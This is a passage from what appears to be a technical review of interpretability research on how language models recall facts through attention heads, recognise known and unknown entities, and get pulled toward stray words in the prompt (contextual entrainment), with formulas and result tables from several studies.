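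Mixed heads use both the subject and the relation. On the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation's tokens contributed 1.08 to the score for "games" and 1.03 to the score for "basketball" through one mixed head. The subject's tokens added 0.40 to "basketball" and less to "games", which put "basketball" ahead by 1.43 to 1.35.

The researchers also tested what subject heads would extract from a name if they gave it their full attention. For Michael Jordan, one country head produced "USA", "America" and "Chicago", but another produced "Jordan" and "Nile". The second head may partly have been copying the surname, but "Nile" suggests that it also picked up the region around the country of Jordan. If so, the vector at "Jordan" represented both the player and the place, and merging a name does not fully remove the other meanings of its last token. The same could be true of "Jack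 London". Because the test assumed full attention, it doesn't show how much the second head would affect a real answer.

A head can also get a fact wrong when the name is unambiguous. For the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, one country head ranked "Swedish" and "Sweden" above "Danish".

### How the contributions add up

Because the heads' outputs add up, a model can reach the right answer even if no single head clearly favours it. Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", Pythia-2.8b ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. "Italy" fits both the subject (the Colosseum) and the relation (being in a country), so both raise its score. Albania is a country unrelated to the Colosseum, while Rome is the city where the Colosseum stands.

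An invented example shows how this can go wrong:

| Added to the logit of | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** | **2** |
| Total if the subject heads push 2.5 times as hard | 7 | 7.5 | 2 |

The subject heads alone give Rome the highest score, while the relation heads alone give Italy and Spain the same top score. Together, they give Italy a score of 4 and Rome a score of 3. Rome overtakes Italy if the signal from the subject heads more than doubles. When the signal is 2.5 times as strong, Rome scores 7.5 and Italy scores 7, even though every head still pushes in the same direction.

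Weakening the relation heads has the same effect. If their signal falls to 40% of its original strength, Italy's total drops to 2.8, below Rome's 3, and the model answers Rome. So we can't tell from the wrong answer alone whether the subject had too much influence or the relation had too little.

Relation heads are less useful for ruling out a wrong answer when it is the type of thing the question asks for. If the question is where Jack London was born, they would tend to raise the scores of both "England" and "San Francisco". The model then depends on the signal from the name to distinguish the two, and that signal may be inadequate if the vector at "London" still partly represents the city.

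The evidence that every type of head matters is fairly good. When Chughtai and colleagues removed any one type's direct effect on the logits, the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) rose for all eight relations they report. The increases varied a lot. For country prompts, loss rose by 710% without the relation heads and by 250% without the subject heads, but for sports prompts it rose by only 17% without the subject heads.

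There is much less evidence that misfires cause wrong answers. The model answered most of these prompts correctly, so the experiments show how a wrong answer gets some support, but not that this support ever causes the model to give that answer.

The heads may also be less independent than the additive account suggests. In Google DeepMind's work on athletes, one head mattered most for extracting the sport, and the next five most important heads got much of their signal from what it had already written at the end of the name. A misfire in the first head could therefore spread to the others, and several heads that promote the same answer may be repeating one piece of evidence.

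### How well the account holds in other models

Chughtai and colleagues found all three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the larger Pythia-6.9b, but the relation heads in Pythia-6.9b worked differently. One of them extracted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while reading only from the relation's tokens. When the researchers blocked those tokens from attending to the subject, the head again promoted the same set of sports for every player. Information about the player had evidently moved to words such as "sport" before the head read them. A misread name could affect an answer in the same way, and a late head's attention to the name would then understate the name's influence.

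The earlier steps also vary between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers mattered most at the subject's last token, as before. In Qwen 2.5 models, a family from 2024, early attention layers also had a large effect, and switching off five consecutive ones sharply reduced the number of relevant words the model produced. However, Llama 3.2 3B also depended on early attention in this test.

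Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in attention layers. That is possible, but switching off early attention at the end of a name should also stop the model from combining the name's tokens, which would make the facts hard to retrieve wherever they are stored. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) explained a similar result in GPT-J in much the same way, attributing the effect of early attention to the model recognising and grouping the tokens of the subject's name. In a second test by Choe and colleagues, cutting out the most influential attention layer in Qwen 2.5 1.5B reduced the measured effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for an MLP layer. This also suggests that the facts are not stored in attention, though Choe and colleagues think information may have taken another route around the missing attention layer.

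Newer models do seem to carry information about the relation through individual heads. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained simple classifiers on the heads' contributions in three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, with up to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers chose the correct relation out of five about 90% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 65% when they could use only what each head took from the last token of the first entity. Much of the information about the relation therefore came from other words, which fits the idea of relation heads. But a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use.

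A head's importance also depends on the type of answer. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) compared prompts in which a remembered fact competes with a false statement in the text. Which heads mattered depended much more on the category of the answer than on the category of the subject, and some heads had a strong effect in one category but almost none in others. So a head that causes errors when the answer is a country may be harmless when the answer is a sport.

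None of these later studies repeats the three-way classification of heads. Popovič and Färber cite the additive account as accepted but do not retest it, so the direct evidence for it still comes from models released in 2023 or earlier.

### Tracing why a head attends where it does

Direct logit attribution shows what information a head extracted from "London" but not why the head attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduces a method for explaining why heads attend where they do and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

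The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each residual-stream vector as a sum of features. A feature is a direction that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Because an attention score is a dot product between a query and a key, it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{a,b} f_a^{i}\, f_b^{j}\, (u_a W_Q) \cdot (u_b W_K)$$

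Here $f_a^{i}$ is the strength of feature $a$ at the position the head attends from, $f_b^{j}$ is the strength of feature $b$ at the position it attends to, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the directions of the two features. The formula omits bias and error terms. The largest terms in the sum show which features made the head attend to that position. A second calculation, called head loadings, shows how much each head contributed to a link between two features.

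In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about visiting "Aunt Sally" and then had to complete a sentence that stopped at "Aunt". The heads that retrieved "Sally" attended to it partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead. To produce this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, possibly because other heads compensate when one stops attending.

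A related prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" suggested that some of these heads have a general bias towards name tokens. If the heads that fetch facts share this bias, "London" could attract attention partly because it is a name, whether or not it helps answer the question.

The method might show whether a head in the Jack London question attended to "London" because of features for the writer, for the city or for names in general. Kamath and colleagues did not test such a case, and they leave how models link entities to their attributes for future work. Their method also explains one score at a time, so a researcher who wants to know why a head attended more to "London" than to "novelist" still has to compare the two positions by hand.

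Kamath and colleagues point out that a head's role on one prompt may not be its only role. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) later introduced an interactive tool for examining what a head does across many texts, which could help check whether a supposed "country head" also has other roles.

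## Do models make mistakes when they attend too little to the key words?

If attention heads move little information about an entity to the final position, the model has to predict the answer from the rest of the prompt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that weak attention to the entity was associated with wrong answers in Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model family, at three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). It is harder to tell whether weak attention causes the errors or whether both come from missing knowledge.

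### A question as a set of constraints

Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. Each constraint is a pair $(C_k, V_k)$, where $C_k$ is the string of tokens that states the constraint and $V_k$ is a check that returns 1 if the answer satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise. An answer $Y$ is correct only if $V_k(Y) = 1$ for every $k$.

A question about the year Michael Jordan was born has one constraint, his name. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints, the author and the dates. If the model answers with *The Old Man and the Sea*, published in 1952, it satisfies the first constraint and fails the second. The researchers can therefore test whether the model attended too little to the dates in particular.

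To measure how much a model reads from a constraint, they used the length of the attention contribution, the vector that a head moves from one token to another. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, they took the contribution from each token of the constraint to the final position $T$ and kept the longest:

$$a_{C}^{\ell,h} = \max_{j \in C} \big\lVert c_{Tj}^{\ell,h} \big\rVert$$

They took the maximum because the last token of a name is not always the one that matters. For the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., Llama 2 7B attended mostly to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr."

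The researchers found that accuracy on questions about players' birth years rose with the total contribution from the player's name. The pattern also held when they compared a smaller model with a larger one. Both models were usually right when the name made a relatively large contribution in both, while usually only the larger model was right when the name did so only in that model.

### Predicting errors from attention weights

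The researchers then built SAT Probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the attention weights on the constraint. For each head, it takes the largest weight from the final position to any token of the constraint, $A_C^{\ell,h}$. It then combines these weights by logistic regression:

$$P(\text{constraint satisfied}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{\ell,h} w_{\ell,h}\, A_C^{\ell,h}\Big)$$

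The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the offset $b$ and one coefficient $w$ per head, so there are 1,024 coefficients for Llama 2 7B and 5,120 for the 70B model. If a question has several constraints, SAT Probe multiplies their probabilities.

The test used ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts. Seven have a single constraint, and three have two (books by author and date, Nobel laureates by birthplace, and words by first and last letter). The researchers compared SAT Probe with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer. For four datasets, they also measured the entity's popularity by the number of site links on its Wikidata page.

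The table shows the results for Llama 2 70B on the single-constraint datasets as AUROC scores. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Question | Model's accuracy | SAT Probe | Confidence | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 66% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Football team's founding year | 38% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
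| Film's director | 86% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Song's performer | 44% | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Person's citizenship | 69% | 0.78 | 0.58 | – |
| Organisation's headquarters | 66% | 0.74 | 0.74 | – |
| Person's mother tongue | 46% | 0.98 | 0.82 | – |

Attention to the name clearly helps predict whether the answer is right. On the birth-year questions, the 70B model got 73% wrong in the fifth that SAT Probe scored lowest and 6% wrong in the fifth it scored highest. But the model's confidence predicted errors better in the first four rows, as it did for the two smaller models. SAT Probe's advantage is that it can score each constraint separately, whereas confidence gives one number for the whole answer.

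The probe's score of 0.98 for mother tongues looks suspiciously high. Llama 2's accuracy on these questions was between 46% and 48% at every model size, while its accuracy on birth years rose with size from 18% to 66%. If getting the mother tongue right depended on what the model knew, we would expect the largest model to do better. Answers were marked correct only if they exactly matched the expected answer, so the probe may partly have learned which prompts led to an answer in the expected form.

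Attention weights work for SAT Probe even though a head can give a word a large weight and move little information from it. A version of the probe that used the lengths of the contributions instead scored within 0.05 of the original on every single-constraint dataset. One likely reason the weights work is that the probe has a separate coefficient for each head, so it can learn to ignore heads whose weights mean little.

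However, SAT Probe shows only a correlation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not change the model's attention to see whether its answers changed, and they acknowledge that the model sometimes attended to a constraint and still answered incorrectly.

### Is the entity simply obscure?

The subject's obscurity could explain both the weak attention and the wrong answer. If Llama 2 learned almost nothing about a minor basketball player, the vector at his name contains little useful information, and more attention to it would not produce his birth year.

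The same experiments provide some support for this. Llama 2 was more accurate about players with more site links, and attention weights alone were enough to predict a player's popularity. For players not used to fit the predictor, the rank correlation between predicted and actual popularity was at least 0.65 at all three model sizes.

On the other hand, SAT Probe predicted errors better than popularity did in all 12 comparisons (four datasets and three models), although once by only 0.01, so attention carries some information that the count of site links lacks. That doesn't answer the objection, because site links are a rough guide to what a model has learned, and attention would beat them even if it simply reflected the model's knowledge of each player. The advantage was also less reliable when the researchers trained one probe on all the single-constraint datasets. For the 70B model on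 football teams, that probe scored 0.71, below the 0.76 for popularity.

A cleaner test keeps the entity the same and changes only its name. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, did this with the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 2B (2024). They asked questions such as "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and repeated them with a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. When they copied the residual stream at the name from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt, accuracy rose by 10.6 points, almost the whole difference.

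Gemma had evidently learned many of these facts but failed to retrieve them from the rare name, so there can be little information to read at a name even when the model has the knowledge. The result also suggests that the problem starts at the name itself, before late heads read from it. Che and Li did not measure attention in this test, so we don't know whether those heads also attended less to the rare names.

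### Features for known and unknown entities

To test for causation, researchers need to change something inside the model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that indicate whether a model recognises a name, and then altered them. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024.

They first asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as a film's director or a city's country. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders, the same tool that Kamath and colleagues later applied to attention, to split the vector at the last token of each name into features. For each feature they calculated

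$$s = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of entities in each group for which the feature is active. They picked the feature whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, so that it worked for films and cities as well as players. They found an unknown-entity feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.07) between either feature and the predictability of the token on ordinary web text. They tested this because the model can guess the end of a famous title more easily, so the features could simply have been tracking how predictable the text is.

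They then steered the models by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream at a chosen strength. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-entity direction also increased refusals, but the known-entity direction did not reduce them.

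Steering also changed attention. In Gemma 2 2B, two of the heads that fetch attributes are L18H5 (layer 18, head 5) and L20H3. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the first promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors" and the second promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the end of a known name reduced these heads' attention to the name, and adding the known-entity direction to an unknown name increased it.

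Any large change to a vector might alter the attention it receives, so Ferrando and colleagues compared each effect of steering with an entity feature to the effects of steering with ten random features. The table shows how many times the entity feature had a significantly larger effect than the random features on average attention in the later layers.

| Model | Known-entity feature raised attention | Unknown-entity feature lowered attention |
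|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown-entity feature lowered attention in 9 of 10 comparisons. Overall, this is fairly good evidence that altering the recognition signal at a name can change how strongly later heads attend to that name.

But the steering experiment doesn't show that weak attention causes wrong answers. Steering changed both attention and refusals, and the refusals may have changed by a route that doesn't involve attention to the name. Testing the causal claim would require reducing attention to a known name without changing the vector there, then checking whether the model gets the fact wrong.

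### Later tests of the features

Several later experiments confirm that models distinguish known from unknown entities, but they provide weaker evidence that the features Ferrando and colleagues found control behaviour in ordinary use.

Che and Li retested the same two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strong steering worked again, raising the refusal rate on unknown entities from 33% to 79%. But this steering pushed the unknown-entity feature beyond any value it took on the unedited questions. When they set the feature to a high value within its normal range, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

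They also matched 148 questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. The model declined to answer the unknown-entity questions 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from these questions into the known-entity ones reproduced only 12% of that gap, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. The known-entity feature also had little effect in the alias test, where copying its value into the rare-name prompt changed accuracy by −0.2 points.

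The model could spread the recognition signal over many features, so testing only one may miss part of it. Che and Li therefore tried a broader direction, the average difference between the vectors for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value from unknown to known entities reproduced 89% of the gap in refusals, but copying it from known to unknown entities removed only 7%. In Gemma the figures were 27% and 61%. Recognition therefore does seem to affect refusals at normal strengths, but in different ways in the two models. These tests measured refusals and accuracy, so they don't show whether normal changes in recognition also change attention.

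Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap between detecting an unknown entity and acting on it. They asked the same chat model 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. The output of a single attention head in layer 9 separated the two groups perfectly. Yet when they took a feature that responded to unrecognised names and amplified it by up to 50 times, refusals did not change. This feature came from layer 22, later than the feature Ferrando and colleagues steered, which may be why the results differ. The invented names also sound invented, so the perfect detection may overstate how well the model would spot an unfamiliar person with an ordinary name.

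The detection result extends to a larger and newer model. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separates known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. Steering this feature did not make the model better at choosing which questions to decline. Switching off 200 features together raised the rate of wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and lowered the rate of correct ones from 8% to zero.

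### How recognising a name can stop a refusal

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer, so it hallucinates only when it fails to decline. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described how this can happen in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's 2024 model. They traced the links between features, then tested their explanation by strengthening or weakening features.

Given plain text ending "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". Given the same thing as a user's question to the assistant, it replied with an apology that it could find no record of such a sports figure. In the second case, a group of "can't answer" features was active. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant switch this group on, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group more strongly.

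For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers boosted these features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the known-answer features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

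The same process may explain a natural error. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Substantially weakening them led the model to decline to answer. Karpathy's name apparently activated these features enough to suppress the default of declining, even though the model could not name any of his papers.

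This account shares some weaknesses with the steering experiments. The researchers needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method also doesn't explain why heads attend where they do, so it cannot show whether the known-entity features raise attention to the name, as they do in Gemma and Llama.

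Smaller models may not decline by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B, a 2025 model, 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts that were probably in its training data. The model got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and declined none. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. The year seems to have triggered these refusals, rather than the model recognizing that it did not know the entity.

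Kazei also steered the model away from refusing. Most refusals became wrong answers, but correct answers stayed correct. At least in this model, whether it starts answering seems partly separate from whether it can retrieve the fact.

### A familiar name for an unfamiliar entity

Suppose a user asks where Michael Jordan was born, meaning a town councillor of that name whom the model knows nothing about. None of these experiments tested such a case, so what follows is an inference from them.

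The name "Michael Jordan" alone would probably activate the known-entity features, because they respond to the basketball player. They could then suppress the model's default of declining to answer, as they seem to have done for Karpathy. If they also raise attention to the name, the heads that fetch attributes would read more from the vector at "Jordan", which holds facts about the player. The model might therefore confidently answer "Brooklyn" when asked about a councillor called Michael Jordan, although it would have declined the same question about a councillor called Michael Batkin.

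The Karpathy error supports only part of this. It suggests that recognising a name can stop a model from refusing even when it lacks the requested fact, but the user did mean the famous Karpathy. The changes in attention were observed in other models, and under steering that may have been stronger than anything that happens normally.

Word order should matter too, as it does for "Jack London, the novelist". If the prompt opens with "Michael Jordan, the town councillor", any recognition feature at "Jordan" must be exactly as active as it is for "Michael Jordan, the basketball player". If "the town councillor" comes before the name, the vector at "Jordan" can reflect that description, but may still mostly represent the player.

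An error of this kind would reverse the pattern that Yuksekgonul and colleagues found, because strong attention to the name would accompany a wrong answer. SAT Probe might even rate the answer as reliable. The model would attend too little to the words "town councillor", so a probe could catch the mistake only if it treated them as a separate constraint.

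## How can a single word in the prompt pull the answer towards itself?

When Llama 3.1 8B completes "Greece is located on the continent of", it confidently gives the right answer. Putting the word "Asia" before the sentence makes that wrong answer much more likely. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) named this tendency contextual entrainment. A model raises the probability of any token that already appeared in the prompt, whether or not it is relevant to the question.

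### How much a stray word matters

Niu and colleagues took simple facts from a dataset called LRE, turned them into questions, and put one of four kinds of context in front of each. For "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the contexts looked like this:

| Kind of context | Example | Distracting word |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
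| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

They tested GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In all five models, the distracting word's logit rose significantly after related, irrelevant and random contexts. Its probability was usually between 0.001% and 0.1% without the context, and Niu and colleagues report that it could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. These are the averages for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

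| Context | Rise in distractor's logit | Distractor's probability | Correct answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 4.08 | 0.5% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | 4.92 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random | 4.01 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

Raising a token's logit by 4 makes it about 55 times as likely relative to any token whose logit is unchanged. But "Promotion" is so unlikely as the colour of a mango that it stays very unlikely even after this increase. Entrainment is more likely to cause a wrong answer when the distracting word was already plausible, such as a place name in a question about a place.

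A false statement had a stronger effect than a true one. In a question about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment happens regardless of meaning, but that meaning affects how strong it is. They don't explain why a false statement is more distracting.

### How entrainment differs from completing a pattern

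Researchers already knew about attention heads that copy from the prompt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely to come next. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. The first head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the vector at "sat" records that "cat" came before.
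2. At the second "cat", the induction head looks for a position that followed an earlier "cat". It finds "sat" and raises the logit of that token.

An induction head can copy even random tokens, but only if the token before the copied one appears again. In "Asia. Greece is located on the continent of", no token before "Asia" appears again, so the head has no pattern to complete. Entrainment by a single word therefore needs another explanation.

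Entrainment is harder to separate from induction when the prompt contains whole sentences. In "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the word "is" comes just before "Tokyo" and again just before the answer, so an induction head could also raise the score of "Tokyo". Experiments with such sentences may measure both effects. Niu and colleagues did not report how many of the heads behind entrainment are also induction heads.

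They also distinguish the two by meaning, which affects entrainment but has little effect on the copying of sequences. Later work makes this distinction less sharp. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found induction heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens. Models also use these heads to translate words. When the researchers ablated the token-level induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

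### Searching for the heads responsible

Niu and colleagues searched the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B for "entrainment heads". Testing heads one at a time can miss those that work together, so they used differentiable masking, which searches over all the heads at once while keeping the model's weights fixed.

Each head $h$ has a gate that can switch it off by setting its output to zero. A learnable number $l_h$ controls the gate. At each training step, the method adds random noise to $l_h$ and sets the gate according to whether the result is positive. An on/off switch gives training no slope to follow, so the method uses a smooth approximation of the switch when it works out how to adjust $l_h$. If we write $\sigma(l_h)$ for the probability that the gate switches head $h$ off, training tries to minimise

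$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(\text{distractor}) - \ell(\text{correct}) + \frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{h}\sigma(l_h)$$

where $\ell$ is a token's logit with the current heads off, $|H|$ is the number of heads and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the last term. The first two terms reward the search for increasing the correct answer's lead over the distractor. The last term penalises it for switching off many heads.

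The search found 36 entrainment heads for questions about capital cities. Across 15 relations, the number ranged from 30 for the languages of countries to 110 for the makers of products, or about 3% to 11% of all heads. The table shows average logits on capital-city questions not used in the search.

| Heads | Token | Without distracting sentence | With distracting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on | Correct answer | 19.51 | 20.68 |
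| All on | Distractor | 8.75 | 12.99 |
| 36 off | Correct answer | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| 36 off | Distractor | 7.87 | 8.01 |

The distracting sentence normally raised the distracting word's logit by 4.24, but by only 0.14 when the 36 heads were turned off. This is strong evidence that the word gets its boost through these heads.

There is much less evidence here that the boost causes wrong answers. Even with the distracting sentence and every head on, the model almost always ranked the correct capital first among all tokens, with an average rank of 1.00. The distractor's average rank rose from about 1,757 to about 38.

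One example suggests that the heads do more than copy words. When the researchers put "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" before a question about the capital of Nigeria, "Berlin" ranked second and "Moscow" fourth. Switching off the 36 heads moved the two words to 53rd and 68th. "Berlin" wasn't in the prompt, so the heads apparently helped bring in a fact about Germany as well as the word "Moscow".

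Switching off these heads had a fairly small effect on most other abilities. Average accuracy on ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 56.3% to 55.5%. Accuracy at correcting spelling and translating words from a few examples fell by up to 3 percentage points when any of the model's top three answers counted. Accuracy fell more on some factual questions. When only the top answer counted, accuracy at naming the country of a landmark fell from 72% to 54.5%. Niu and colleagues consider this measure unreliable because some questions have several good answers (apples can be red or green), but this objection seems weaker for landmarks.

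### Does each kind of question have its own heads?

Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation because the search found different heads for different relations. But repeating the search for the same relation also gave different results. Five further runs on capital cities each found between 60 and 96 heads. For any two runs, 32% to 55% of the heads found by either run were found by both. That is more than the 3% or so to 5% expected from random selection, but the runs still differ enough that finding different heads for two relations is not good evidence that the relations use different mechanisms.

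Switching off the capital-city heads also increased the correct answer's lead over the distractor for all 14 other relations, though by less than switching off each relation's own heads did.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested directly whether relations share entrainment heads. They used 19 relations from four families:

- associations, such as a country and its capital
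- attributes, such as a banana and its colour
- parts and wholes, such as a wheel and a car
- categories, such as a sparrow and a bird

Each distracting sentence was true but about something else, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". Similar searches on Llama 3.1 8B, run for each relation separately, for each family, and for a mixture of all 19 relations, each kept the 80 highest-scoring heads.

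They measured how far switching off a set of heads $S$ undid the harm from the distracting sentence. Let $M$ be the correct answer's lead, meaning its logit minus the distractor's. The harm is the drop in the lead,

$$D = M(\text{clean prompt}) - M(\text{distracting prompt})$$

and the normalised recovery is the share of that drop that switching off the heads restores:

$$R_S = \frac{M_S(\text{distracting prompt}) - M(\text{distracting prompt})}{D}$$

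Here $M_S$ is the lead with the heads in $S$ turned off. Zheng and Shi counted only the 1,722 of 2,280 test prompts where the model originally favoured the right answer and the drop was at least 0.5.

| 80 heads from a search on | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| All 19 relations together | 1.46 |
| The tested relation only | 1.40 |
| The tested relation's family | 1.31 |
| None (random heads) | −0.09 |

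A recovery of 1 means that the correct answer's lead is back to what it was without the distracting sentence. A recovery above 1 is an over-correction, because the lead is larger than that.

The average logits for capital cities from Niu and colleagues show how this can happen. The distracting sentence reduced the correct answer's lead from 10.76 to 7.69, a drop of 3.07. Switching off the 36 heads then raised the lead by 5.51 to 13.20, a recovery of about 1.8 times the drop. Some of the excess is unrelated to distraction, since switching off the heads also raised the lead from 10.76 to 11.62 on prompts without a distracting sentence. Most of the rest comes from the distracting sentence itself, which also helps the correct answer, presumably by making it clearer that the question asks for a city. That help remains after the distractor has lost its boost. The search does not penalize either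 effect, because it rewards a larger lead without limit.

A recovery of 1.46 is therefore not better than one of 1.40 if the aim is to restore the model's normal behaviour, but the result shows that one shared set can work about as well as 19 separate ones. Over-correction depends on the number of heads. With 40 heads instead of 80, recovery was 0.72 for the shared set and 0.65 for the relation-specific sets.

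Zheng and Shi also tried a gentler intervention, replacing the shared heads' outputs at the final position with their outputs from the same prompt without the distracting sentence. On 100 prompts, this recovered 60% of the lost lead, compared with 6.5% for heads that the searches rarely found. The 60% figure is probably a better estimate of how much of the effect passes through the shared heads at that position.

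Heads found for one relation also worked on others, and worked better when the relations were similar in meaning. Average recovery was 1.40 on the same relation, 0.96 on other relations in the same family and 0.84 on relations in other families. The difference between 0.96 and 0.84 is only just statistically significant, but 0.84 is still a substantial recovery. Llama 3.1 8B therefore seems to use many of the same heads for every relation, along with some that matter more for particular ones.

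The overlap between the sets supports this. On average, the shared set had 33 heads in common with each relation-specific set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 shared heads appeared in at least one relation-specific set, but with 19 sets of 80 heads, about 63 would do so by chance. They found similar patterns in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Turning off the shared heads also did less damage on questions without a distracting sentence. The original model ranked the correct answer in its top three on 82.9% of these questions. This rose to 84.1% with the shared heads off but fell to an average of 78.5% with a relation-specific set off. One likely reason is that a search on capital cities can pick up heads that the model needs to recall capitals, while a search on many relations favours heads that contribute to entrainment in all of them.

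### From single words to whole sentences

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested whether a prompt also makes a model more likely to repeat a whole sentence. They studied 26 models from seven families. For a sentence $c$ with $n$ tokens, placed before a question $q$, they measured the average rise in log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log \pi(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log \pi(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\Big]$$

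Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives a token after the text to the right of the bar, and $c_{<i}$ is the part of the sentence before token $i$. If "Paris is part of France" comes before "Which country is Tokyo in?", the measure shows how much more likely the model becomes to answer with that sentence about Paris. The measure rose for both true and false sentences. Induction heads would partly explain this rise, because the probability of each token after the first is measured with the start of an already seen sentence in place. The rise is therefore weaker evidence of a separate entrainment mechanism than the single-word experiments.

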